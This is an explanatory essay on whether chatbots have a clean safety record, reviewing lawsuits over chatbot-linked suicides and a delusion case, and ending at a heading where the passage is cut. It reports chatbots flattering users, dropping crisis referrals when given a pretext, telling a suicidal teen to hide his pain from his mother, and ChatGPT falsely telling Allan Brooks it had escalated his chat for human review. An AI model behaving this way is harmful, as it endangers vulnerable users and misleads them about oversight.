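# Chatbot-linked suicides and delusions, and the claim that language models have been deployed without serious incident

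## What is the claim that chatbots have been deployed without serious incident?

Chatbots built on large language models became a mass consumer product after the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a TED interview that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week (The Singju Post, *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the future of AI safety*). Later that year, OpenAI estimated that more than a million ChatGPT users, about 0.15% of the total, showed signs of severe mental distress, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026). That estimate implies a user base of roughly 670 million or more. Neither user count includes rival products such as Google's Gemini, and both date from 2025, so the number of people using chatbots today is probably higher.

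Altman told the TED audience that OpenAI was "very proud of the safety track record". But parents and spouses have alleged, in lawsuits and in the press, that a chatbot contributed to the death of someone they loved, in some cases a child. Diel and colleagues note that the claims in such lawsuits are unadjudicated, and that case reports can neither show how common a harm is nor prove what caused it. They add that the reports recur often enough to have drawn the attention of clinicians and regulators.

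How far the two accounts conflict depends on what counts as a safe record. People who say that language models have been deployed without serious incident may mean at least four different things, and evidence that disproves one may not affect another.

### The products

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict which words come next. Further training enables it to answer questions and hold a conversation. Older chatbots followed rules. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, for example, picked out key words in what a person typed and turned them into open-ended questions. A language model composes each reply afresh, so its developer cannot review everything it will say before releasing it. The developer can test a sample of conversations, release the product and watch what happens. Much of the argument about safety records concerns what happens after release.

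A general chatbot is a language model product sold for any task, such as ChatGPT or Gemini. A companion chatbot is built for ongoing personal or role-played relationships, such as Character.AI or Replika. The distinction depends on what the company is selling, which doesn't always match how people use the product. In the surveys that Diel and colleagues collected, between 24% and 48.7% of users said they used language models for their mental health. Much of the harm reported in the literature, including the most serious outcomes, arose when people turned to general chatbots without a clinician involved. General chatbots have also been becoming more like companion chatbots. At TED, Altman described a new memory feature that would let ChatGPT "get to know you over the course of your lifetime".

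Both kinds of product are prone to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In an ordinary exchange, the model might praise a mediocre business plan. Agreement is much more serious when the user believes that the neighbours are spying on him, or that his family would be better off without him.

### Four versions of the claim

- On the no-harm claim, deployed language models have seriously hurt nobody. One well-documented case would refute it, provided the evidence showed that the chatbot was a contributing cause, meaning that without it the harm would have been less likely, later or milder.
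- On the no-catastrophe claim, they have caused no mass-casualty or society-wide disaster. It would take a disaster of that size, traced to a deployed model, to refute this. A few dozen separate suicides would not do it, however solid the proof in each. (Whether a very large number of separate deaths would add up to a society-wide disaster is less clear.)
- On the low-rate claim, serious harm is rare for the amount of use, or the benefits outweigh it. Testing the first half takes a count of harms, a count of users and a background rate, which is how often the same people would have come to the same harm with no chatbot. Testing the second half takes a measure of the benefits too, and some view on whether one person's benefit can make up for another person's death.
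- On the caught-early claim, gradual release exposes problems while they are small, and developers then fix them. The evidence against it would be a problem that nobody noticed until people had died, a warning that a developer received and left alone, or a fix that didn't work.

### Who holds the no-harm claim?

Hardly anyone seems to have claimed outright that chatbots have been deployed without serious incident. The closest statement came from Michael Schwarz, Microsoft's chief economist, on a World Economic Forum panel in Geneva in May 2023. Discussing when to regulate, Schwarz said that governments first required driving licences after dozens of people had died in car accidents, and he thought that was the right order. He then asked whether anybody had yet lost a thousand dollars because of AI. The Sociable quotes him as answering that it would be wrong to regulate where there is "not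 even a thousand dollars of damage".

Even Schwarz claimed only that harm had not happened yet. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Economist Warns Bad Actors Will Use AI to Cause Damage* (2023) reports that, on the same panel, he said he was confident that bad actors would use AI and that it would "cause real damage". Within the year, his claim about the record so far could be disputed. IMD's *Four ways to ensure your AI products and tools are ethical* describes a Belgian widow who said that a chatbot made by Chai Research had encouraged her husband to end his life. The European Union's draft AI rules classed that chatbot as low-risk.

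People with a far more relaxed view of AI than the families' do not claim that it has been harmless either. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and reject talk of imminent superintelligence. Yet they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that companion chatbots and the harmful effects of sycophancy, including "AI psychosis", had taken most observers by surprise. The press and some clinicians use that phrase for delusions that develop around heavy chatbot use, but it is not a diagnosis. In *Are large language models worth it?*, the written version of a keynote talk to people who build language models, the researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) stated that the models "are already harming people today".

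OpenAI doesn't claim that chatbots have been deployed without serious incident. *How we think about safety and alignment*, its statement of principles from March 2025, describes risks ranging from "already present to speculative" and from harm to a single person to the irrecoverable loss of human thriving. By October 2025, Sam Altman was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about AI setting out to take over, according to the summary of the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

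So refuting the no-harm claim alone would not achieve much, because the only identifiable person who came close to holding it spoke in 2023 and expected later events to make that view out of date.

### Who holds the no-catastrophe claim?

One defender of this claim is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, when critics called the company reckless for giving its language models away. He replied in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that open generative models had been around for several years without "massive use" for disinformation, cyberattacks or the design of lethal pathogens, and that current systems posed no existential risk. He later made a similar argument at a United Nations open-source event, where he called the cyber and bioweapon dangers "very widely overstated". Belshaw (2026) transcribed the speech in *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

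TechSpot's *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat* reports that Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, tested ChatGPT by trying to talk it into killing everyone, beginning with a request about thermonuclear war. In TechSpot's paraphrase, he regards today's models as quite safe, if not perfect.

Both men were answering people who fear mass death or the loss of human control, so LeCun looked for pathogens and Ng for a nuclear launch. Neither test covers a months-long conversation between a chatbot and one unhappy teenager, so the families' allegations don't contradict what LeCun and Ng said. The two men's evidence also has no bearing on whether the allegations are true.

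In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, declared that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted. He observed that rival models were bunching together on benchmarks, that no single firm had pulled away, and that models still needed people to prompt them and check their work. He concluded that predictions of runaway superintelligence and mass job loss had failed. He did not discuss harm to users, so his post is better left out of the argument about the safety record.

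### Who holds the low-rate claim?

Altman's remark about the track record is the clearest example, and it matters what question he was answering. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, had asked how many people had left OpenAI's safety team, and why. Altman said that he didn't know the exact number and that people held different views about AI safety. Then he said: "I would really point to our track record." Something like 10% of the world used OpenAI's systems a lot, he went on, and the company was proud of its record. (The 500 million weekly users he had mentioned a few minutes earlier come to about 6% of the world, so the 10% was either loose talk or a newer count.)

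Altman's remark amounts to a claim that the rate of harm is low, because it pairs a vast number of users with a record to be proud of. He gave no count of harms to compare with the number of users, so the remark is closer to an expression of confidence than to a measurement.

Some versions of the claim appeal to benefits. NPR's *What OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks of AI disaster scenarios* (2025) summarizes the same interview as explaining why Altman thinks, in NPR's words, "the rewards outweigh the risks". LeCun made a similar argument in TIME, saying that the printing press also helped people with bad intentions, and that the benefits of such technologies are "so overwhelming, you might want to live with those risks". He was talking about deliberate misuse. Harm from ordinary use is different because the person at risk is the customer, who may be a child.

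A low rate of serious harm can also mean many victims. If a product has 500 million users and seriously harms one in a million of them each year, it harms 500 people a year. OpenAI's own estimate can likewise be read either way, because 0.15% of its users is a million people. The estimate can't settle whether the rate of harm is low, because it comes from OpenAI's internal classifiers, which, as Diel and colleagues note, nobody has independently verified. It also counts users who showed signs of distress, many of whom may have been in distress before they opened the app.

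### Who holds the caught-early claim?

OpenAI's policy treats deployment as a way to make AI safer. In its March 2025 statement, the company recalled that in 2019 it had at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. At the time, it thought advanced AI would arrive in one jump. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and wrote that in that case developers make each new system safe by studying the one already in use. The company releases a model, observes what goes wrong, fixes it, and applies the lesson to the next, more powerful model. It therefore concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Altman made the argument more briefly at TED, where he spoke of getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low".

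Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected to the company's account of the GPT-2 launch. OpenAI has also changed its wording. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted a version in which the old approach meant caution "disproportionate to their apparent power". OpenAI's page now reads "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which is slightly less critical of the old approach.

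Some safety researchers hold a version of the claim too. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* that alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, is easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, argued in the same article that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. He also warned that this is still alignment "on easy mode", since the models aren't yet superhuman. By "we", Garriga-Alonso means humanity, so his claim could be right about extinction even though an individual user may not survive a single failure.

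Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed argument for why problems should surface early. *AI as Normal Technology*, their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that no organisation will hand consequential decisions to a system until it has proved reliable "in less critical contexts". A robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster, for example, would be shut down and redesigned immediately. That passage is about catastrophe, and they explicitly set aside everyday misbehaviour such as toxic chatbot output. The argument can be extended to chatbots only if conversation counts as a less critical context. That seems right for most conversations but is plainly wrong for those with a suicidal user, and a general chatbot has such users from its first day on sale, without having had to pass any earlier test.

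The same essay gives a reason to doubt that the feedback would work. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that when a car or an aircraft fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Harm from social media is extremely hard to trace to the product, and the research is still inconclusive. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. Chatbot-linked deaths look more like the social media case, except that a chatbot leaves a transcript.

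Anderson objected that people fear a power that grows exponentially, and that a good track record guarantees little about such a power. Altman replied that a company has to care about safety all the way along the curve. The families' complaint is about the present, and it is that the stakes were never low for the people who died. It is fair to hold OpenAI to that standard, since the company included children in the scope of its process. Its earlier statement, *Our approach to AI safety*, presents learning from real-world use as a strength and calls the protection of children "one critical focus" of its safety work.

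LeCun's comparisons show the harm that learning by trial and error can do. He told TIME that airliners became very safe through decades of fine tuning and careful engineering, and that AI would become safe in the same way. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the process. More recently, in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he dismissed doomsday scenarios by saying that email brought spam and scams and "we fixed those too".

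A record without serious incidents can also mislead the organisation that holds it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term normalization of deviance for the process by which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standard because earlier departures brought no disaster. She developed the idea in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven crew members. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, though the design did not allow for it. The shuttles came back safely each time, and NASA gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. To apply the idea to a chatbot developer, one would have to show what standard the company had set for itself, that its staff knew the product fell short of it, and that they carried on because nothing terrible had happened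 so far.

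## Which suicides have been linked to chatbots, and what do the records show?

Since one well-documented death would refute the no-harm claim, the quality of the records matters more here than the number of cases. Eight suicides have left the most public detail. There are many others: Alice Carrier's lawyers said in June 2026 that OpenAI alone faced 18 similar suits from families, as Hamit (2026), in *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide*, reported. (Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, belongs with the delusion cases.)

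Most of what the public knows about these deaths comes from complaints, the documents that open lawsuits and set out what the plaintiff's lawyers mean to prove. The lawyers have usually read the chat logs, so a complaint is good evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but they quote the parts that help their client.

### Companion chatbots

The first death to attract wide attention was that of the Belgian man whose widow blamed Chai Research's chatbot. The newspaper La Libre reported his story in March 2023, calling him Pierre. He was in his thirties and had become very anxious about climate change. For about six weeks he confided in Eliza, a character on the Chai app. A language model wrote Eliza's replies, and the character shared only a name with Weizenbaum's program. His widow showed the newspaper parts of the conversations and said that without them he would still be alive. Chai Research responded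 by adding a message that directed users to help when they mentioned suicide, which suggests that Pierre had seen no such message. The newspaper protected the family's identity, so outsiders can't check his medical history or read the rest of the log.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after about ten months on Character.AI, where he talked mostly to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. A therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder in the months before his death. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. According to *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025), she alleged that the bot told Sewell to "come home" after he had expressed suicidal thoughts on the platform, and that it did not direct him to a helpline.

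The "come home" line is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sewell wrote about coming home in that last exchange and did not openly mention dying. In an earlier exchange published by The New York Times, he did mention suicide, and the character told him not to talk that way. His mother's suit also quotes a worse reply, which seems to dismiss his doubts about a plan. Character.AI said it was heartbroken and announced new safety features, including a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention line.

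Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who lived in Colorado, died in November 2023, before Sewell, but her parents did not sue until September 2025. She had used Character.AI for about three months and confided in a character called Hero. Her parents, who knew she had mild anxiety, allege that she repeatedly told Hero she was suicidal and that the app did not direct her to help or alert anyone. In published excerpts, the character urges her not to think that way and promises to work through it with her. Character.AI expressed sympathy and said it had invested heavily in safety. As with Sewell, the published excerpts came from the family's side.

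### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, subscribed to ChatGPT and used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. He began using it regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and the rules for his driving test. He died on 11 April 2025. His parents' lawyers point out that this was the day of Altman's TED interview.

The fullest public account of Adam's case is the *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the law firm that represents his parents. The lawyers say his conversations with ChatGPT turned from homework to loneliness and loss in late autumn. In December, Adam wrote that when his anxiety was bad, it calmed him to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT replied that he was not alone and that many anxious people took comfort in the same idea. In the quoted passage, it did not suggest that he speak to anyone. The lawyers allege that from January, ChatGPT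 answered his questions about methods in detail. By March, he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT.

The lawyers describe four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April, and Adam told ChatGPT about all of them. After the third and fourth, it suggested medical attention. After the second, he wrote that he had tried to let his mother see an injury and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT agreed that this hurt and added, "You're not invisible to me." Three days later, when he described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT said it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. He then wrote that he wanted to leave something where a person would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to. This is probably the most serious exchange in the complaint, because Adam was describing a way to be rescued.

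The day before he died, Adam wrote that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT replied that he did not owe them his survival and offered to help him write to them. In their last conversation, hours before his death, it answered practical questions about his preparations and told him, "I know what you're asking".

The family's own complaint also contains evidence for OpenAI's side. When Adam asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal, it told him that he was describing suicidal ideation, and that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". The lawyers write that it answered a series of explicit messages with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help" and then continued the conversation. In one excerpt, they replaced ChatGPT's reply with a bracketed explanation that it resisted at first and gave crisis resources. Adam then said he was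 asking for a fictional character, and ChatGPT answered him. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* adds that his father saw messages in the transcripts encouraging Adam to contact a helpline. Both sides accept that ChatGPT pointed Adam to help, but they disagree about how much that mattered.

According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025, calling the death a tragedy and saying that a full reading of the chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors going back several years before he first used it. In his last weeks, OpenAI said, he had told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people, who ignored him.

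The family's lawyers count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, six times as many. Their count and OpenAI's "more than 100" could both be right, and they probably overlap, because a message that recommends a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions therefore include warnings and referrals as well as any that did harm, so they are not a count of how often it encouraged suicide.

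OpenAI's figure of about 100 referrals is also hard to interpret. According to the family, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages in the conversations for self-harm. If each referral followed a different flagged message, nearly three-quarters of the flagged messages drew no referral. But the software was more than 50% confident about only 181 of the messages, and 100 referrals is a better record against that smaller total. Neither comparison shows when ChatGPT made the referrals. If it made them all during the winter and none in the last week, that would be a much worse record than if it had kept making them regularly until the end. The full transcript would be needed to tell which happened.

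The source of the 377 figure is also unclear. The lawyers present it as a count that OpenAI's systems recorded at the time. But Arshad was already reporting it in August 2025, the day after the family sued, and the parents had found the conversations by searching Adam's devices. The lawyers may have run the messages through OpenAI's moderation tool themselves. If so, the count would show what the software could detect, but not that OpenAI had received a warning while Adam was alive.

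The two sides disagree less about Adam's earlier history than the court filings suggest. The family's lawyers quote him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was "like 11", about five years before his death. That fits OpenAI's account, although both versions rest on what he typed to a chatbot. Both sides also cite his unanswered cries for help. OpenAI uses them as evidence that other people missed the danger, while the family's lawyers quote the exchange about his mother to show that when someone missed it, ChatGPT presented itself as the one who had noticed.

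PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes OpenAI also attributing the harm, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use" of ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* lists the rules OpenAI says he broke, which required a parent's permission, barred use for suicide or self-harm, and forbade users to bypass safety measures. The family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT raised the possibility that Adam was asking for a piece of writing, before he claimed to be. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI programmed it to act.

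OpenAI has given the court the chat transcripts under seal. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context", but did not say there that any quoted line was false. A December update reported that the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. For now, it seems reasonable to accept that ChatGPT wrote the lines quoted in the complaint, and to withhold judgement on how typical they were of seven months of conversation.

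### Zane Shamblin, Austin Gordon and Alice Carrier

The three adults below were all using ChatGPT, and their families sued OpenAI after Adam's had.

Zane Shamblin was 23 and had recently finished a master's degree in Texas when he died in July 2025. He had used ChatGPT since 2023, at first for coursework. His parents had already been worrying about how withdrawn he had become. His case is unusual because CNN journalists read the log of his final night and excerpts from much more of his chat history. The family provided the log, but CNN's reading of the whole night's conversation is still a better check than excerpts chosen by a lawyer. CNN reported that ChatGPT affirmed his intentions over several hours and gave him a crisis line number only late in the conversation. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the lawsuit.

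Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old in Colorado, died in November 2025. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*, he had told ChatGPT that he was sad and discussed his mental health struggles in detail. His mother, Stephanie Gray, alleges that ChatGPT described death in reassuring terms and reworked a favourite childhood book to do the same. CBS News calls the model "ChatGPT 4", which could mean GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The article doesn't report how long he had used ChatGPT or whether it ever pointed him to help.

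OpenAI called Gordon's death "a very tragic situation" and said it had continued to improve how ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress. The exchange his mother complains about ended in late October 2025, two months after the Raines sued. OpenAI had announced several changes in the meantime, including parental controls, but those were unlikely to have protected Gordon, who was 40.

Alice Carrier's case has a much fuller record. *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which the litigation group Tech Justice Law filed with two other firms for her mother, describes her as a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. Some press reports give a different age, such as 19 in Babel's *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI*, a Ukrainian report citing Engadget. The complaint gives 19 as the age of Alice's partner. Alice was diagnosed with borderline personality disorder in high school. She began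 using ChatGPT for technical problems in November 2023 and died on 2 July 2025.

Lawyers for Alice's mother accept that ChatGPT at first responded appropriately. In March 2024, when Alice asked how to deal with suicidal thoughts, it told her to talk to someone she trusted, call a helpline, consider therapy and make a safety plan. The lawyers say its replies remained appropriate through the rest of 2024. They allege that OpenAI's later updates to GPT-4o, which had become her default model in May 2024, made it more agreeable and more intimate. On 1 June 2025, Alice wrote that she was thinking about ways to kill herself. ChatGPT replied that she needed someone to sit with her and offered to "be that person".

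A month later, Alice told ChatGPT that she had wanted to attempt suicide the day before. When it suggested a crisis line, she answered that crisis lines only called the police or hung up. ChatGPT agreed, said that for people like her calling one could "feel downright dangerous", and told her it would not push the idea that night. It also said it would not help her die. But when she wrote that she saw no other way out, it replied that it would probably feel the same if it had been through as much. It repeatedly criticised her partner, and in the final conversation it hinted that the partner was seeing someone else. The partner was in fact at her father's house with her family.

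The lawyers overstate their case in places. Their complaint records that on 1 July, the day before Alice died, ChatGPT gave her a crisis number and told her to reach out to someone. Yet they write near the start that OpenAI's safety systems never once intervened to save her life. CP24's *Canadian mother sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI neither flagged the conversations for human review nor ended them. The summary of Global News' *‘My daughter is gone’* (2026) goes further, stating that ChatGPT did not urge Alice to get help in her final days. The complaint's narrower allegation is that ChatGPT also kept inviting her to keep talking, and that it did not advise her to seek help in the last exchange.

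The evidence that updates changed the chatbot's replies is also less clear than the lawyers suggest. By their own account, GPT-4o replied appropriately to Alice for months. Her relationship was breaking down in the same months as the replies changed, so the log alone can't show whether the cause was the software or what she was writing to it. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the situation "heartbreaking" and, as Hamit reported, said the interactions took place on an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.

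### Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died on 22 April 2026. Unlike Adam Raine and Alice Carrier, he had no known history of mental illness. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives his parents' account. He had used ChatGPT occasionally for nearly three years, for homework, cameras, hiking routes and classic cars. In January 2026 he decided to read Marcus Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that over the next three months it steered him from Stoicism to Nietzsche, nihilism and existentialism, and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death, even though it had information that he was 15.

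At about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life. His parents say that it alerted neither them nor the authorities in the 23 days before his death. They also allege that on the night he died it helped him schedule an Instagram post to appear afterwards. The family is represented by Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center. Neither LBCI nor Tech Justice Law's press release (2026) reports what ChatGPT replied on 30 March or whether it gave him a helpline number. OpenAI had said in June, in response to the Carrier suit, that it trains its models to direct users who express an intent to harm themselves to real-world support.

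If the family's account is right, Mathias's death is harder than Adam's to attribute to a pre-existing illness. But the account is thin so far. According to the press release, police found no family or emotional cause. LBCI, also citing the family, reports that investigators named prolonged exposure to personalised philosophical discussions as a contributing factor. His father, however, speaks of "a few conversations" over three months, which doesn't sound prolonged. The release also says ChatGPT led him into philosophy "unprompted", whereas LBCI reports that he began with a book and a question of his own.

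A family also can't easily be sure that a relative had no earlier troubles. Adam Raine told ChatGPT that it was the only one who knew about his suicide attempts. Mathias's parents may well be right that he had never been in trouble before, but the public evidence so far consists of their word, their lawyers' press release and their account of what the police found.

### How good are the chat logs as records?

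A complete log is close to the best possible evidence of what the chatbot wrote. It is verbatim, usually includes times and dates, and doesn't depend on a grieving person's memory. Investigators of earlier suicides rarely had anything like it.

Almost nobody outside the lawsuits has read a full transcript of these conversations. In the Raine case, the court has the transcripts, but the public has only what each side chose to quote. The complaint in the Carrier case reproduces many exchanges, but lawyers for Carrier's mother selected them. For Gordon's and Habib's conversations, the public has only press reports and a press release about complaints. The bracketed note in the Raine complaint shows that lawyers sometimes cut referrals out of excerpts, so a missing referral is weak evidence that the chatbot never gave one.

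The lawyers' summaries also need checking against the details that follow them. The opening pages of the Raine complaint date the offer to help with a letter to five days before Adam's death, but the complaint later dates the same exchange to 10 April, one day before he died. The discrepancy is minor, but a timeline based on the opening pages would be wrong.

Complaints that describe the same pattern in the same words are not independent evidence of it, because some of the resemblance comes from the lawyers. The Carrier complaint repeats whole passages of the Raine complaint, and one sentence, on how OpenAI designed GPT-4o's replies to hold users' attention, is identical apart from the name of the person who died. Tech Justice Law also helped bring the first lawsuits against Character.AI. The quoted chats are better evidence, because Adam and Alice wrote to ChatGPT separately and their lawyers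 could only quote what they found.

A log also leaves out whatever the person did not type. On Alice's last day, a friend was on the way to see her, and Alice told her not to come. This matters to any account of how isolated Alice was, but someone who had only her conversations with ChatGPT might never learn of it. A log also can't show what a person made of a reply. Adam's log shows that ChatGPT told him to keep things from his mother, but not whether he would have told her about them if it hadn't.

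### What do the cases share, and where do they differ?

Adam Raine, Alice Carrier and Mathias Habib all started using ChatGPT for ordinary practical help and later brought up suicide with it. The conversations continued. In all eight accounts, the company behind the chatbot did not contact a relative or the emergency services.

The most specific resemblance is between Adam and Alice. ChatGPT recommended help to both, but dropped the recommendation when Adam gave it a pretext and when Alice told it that crisis lines were useless. It then carried on in the direction each of them wanted. The quoted text supports this for both. This pattern also explains how OpenAI can count more than 100 referrals for Adam while his parents say that the product failed him.

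The cases otherwise vary a good deal. The people were between 13 and 40 years old. Adam spent hours a day on ChatGPT, while Mathias, by his father's account, had a few conversations in three months, so very heavy use doesn't seem to be common to every case. Sewell and Alice had diagnoses, Adam had by his own account been suicidal for years, and Mathias had no known history. The chatbots' alleged failings range from not mentioning a helpline, in Juliana's case, to telling Adam not to let his family find out.

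OpenAI's answers also vary. In the Raine case, it discussed the facts, partly by drawing on the dead teenager's private messages. It offered the Shamblin and Gordon families sympathy and promised to review the filings. In the Carrier case, it also said that the version she used was no longer available. It may not be able to say the same about Mathias, who was still using ChatGPT in the spring of 2026, but neither his lawyers' press release nor LBCI names the model he used.

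## What happens when a chatbot reinforces a delusion?

Adam Raine and Alice Carrier told ChatGPT that they wanted to die. Other users have told it false things, such as that they had discovered a new kind of mathematics or that a relative was spying on them. It has agreed with these users, one of whom killed his mother.

The press often confuses the terms delusion, psychosis and mania. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) follows the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, in defining a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence. Psychosis is a broader term for a serious loss of contact with reality, mainly involving delusions or hallucinations, such as hearing voices that aren't there. Mania is a state of abnormally high or irritable mood in which a person sleeps very little, talks fast and jumps from one thought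 to the next. A manic person may also have delusions, often about having exceptional gifts, and doctors then call the condition mania with psychotic features.

An AI-associated delusion is a false, fixed belief that arose or grew during heavy use of a chatbot, or centred on the chatbot during that time. The term applies whether or not the chatbot caused the belief.

### Why do clinicians dispute the label "AI psychosis"?

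One objection to the label is that it covers people with quite different problems. Tong and colleagues think the reported cases probably include people with an ordinary psychotic illness whose delusions happen to be about AI, vulnerable people who became psychotic under stress connected with AI, people with mania or depression whose symptoms involve AI, and people who were never psychotic but had strange ideas that a chatbot encouraged. They add that the existing reports aren't enough to reliably tell these groups apart.

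The label also suggests a cause that nobody has established. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, keep the phrase but say they mean it only as a description. Tong and colleagues prefer "AI-induced psychosis" but explain that they don't mean "induced" causally. That seems a poor choice of word, since most readers will take it causally.

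John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, has a more practical complaint. He told the Harvard Gazette, in *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), that after reading the news he had expected a wave of such patients in his clinic, and it never came. In his view the press applies the label whenever AI is involved at all, which drowns out the few people whom a chatbot may really have made ill. His experience is good evidence that emergency departments aren't filling up with people who blame a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about people who never go to hospital, or whose doctors don't ask about chatbots. (Researchers have searched hospital records in Denmark and at Vanderbilt University for such patients.)

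### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from the Toronto area, had used ChatGPT for a couple of years before anything went wrong. He told NPR, in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2026), that he had asked it for weight-loss tips and whether his dog would die from eating shepherd's pie. In May 2025 his young son asked him to watch a video about pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The conversation moved on to the nature of mathematics and reality, and soon ChatGPT was telling him that he was creating a new framework.

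Hill and Freedman (2025), in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens*, reported on the next three weeks in The New York Times. Brooks came to believe his theory could break encryption and make levitation possible. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. His health, work and family life suffered. He became convinced that he was under surveillance and contacted cybersecurity agencies. According to Fortune (2025), he believed the technology underpinning the world was in imminent danger.

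The conversation lasted about 300 hours over 21 days, an average of more than 14 hours a day. Brooks wrote some 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. He gave up the belief after he took it to Google's Gemini, which contradicted it. He then wrote to ChatGPT that it had convinced him he was a genius, when he was "just a fool with dreams and a phone".

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later read the whole exchange with Brooks's permission, as Futurism reported. He found that ChatGPT had repeatedly told Brooks it had escalated the conversation to OpenAI for human review. ProPakistani's *300 Hours with ChatGPT Drove a Man to Delusion and Paranoia* (2025) reports that the claim was false, and that even Adler briefly believed it. Brooks, who was looking for someone to check his sanity, therefore had reason to think that OpenAI's staff were already reviewing the conversation.

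OpenAI told Hill and Freedman that it was "focused on getting scenarios like role play right" and was improving its models' behaviour with the help of mental health experts. The mention of role play suggests that the model may have been continuing a story that Brooks took for fact. But Brooks repeatedly asked whether it was real, which is the obvious way for a user to step out of a story.

It isn't clear that Brooks was deluded in the strict sense. A delusion persists despite conflicting evidence, but Brooks kept asking for evidence and changed his mind when Gemini supplied some. His ideas about mathematics look more like the strange ideas, short of psychosis, that Tong and colleagues describe, though his fear of surveillance is harder to explain that way. If he wasn't deluded in that sense, ChatGPT's answers probably mattered more, because he was still open to persuasion.

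The accounts agree that Brooks had no history of mental illness, but none of them describes a clinical examination, and he worried afterwards that he had an undiagnosed disorder. He had also divorced and closed his recruiting business. Anyone who spends 14 hours a day on one conversation is likely to be sleeping badly too, which can contribute to psychosis. The review *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* points out that an existing vulnerability can also lead someone to use a chatbot heavily, and that the heavy use can then make the illness worse.

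### Stein-Erik Soelberg

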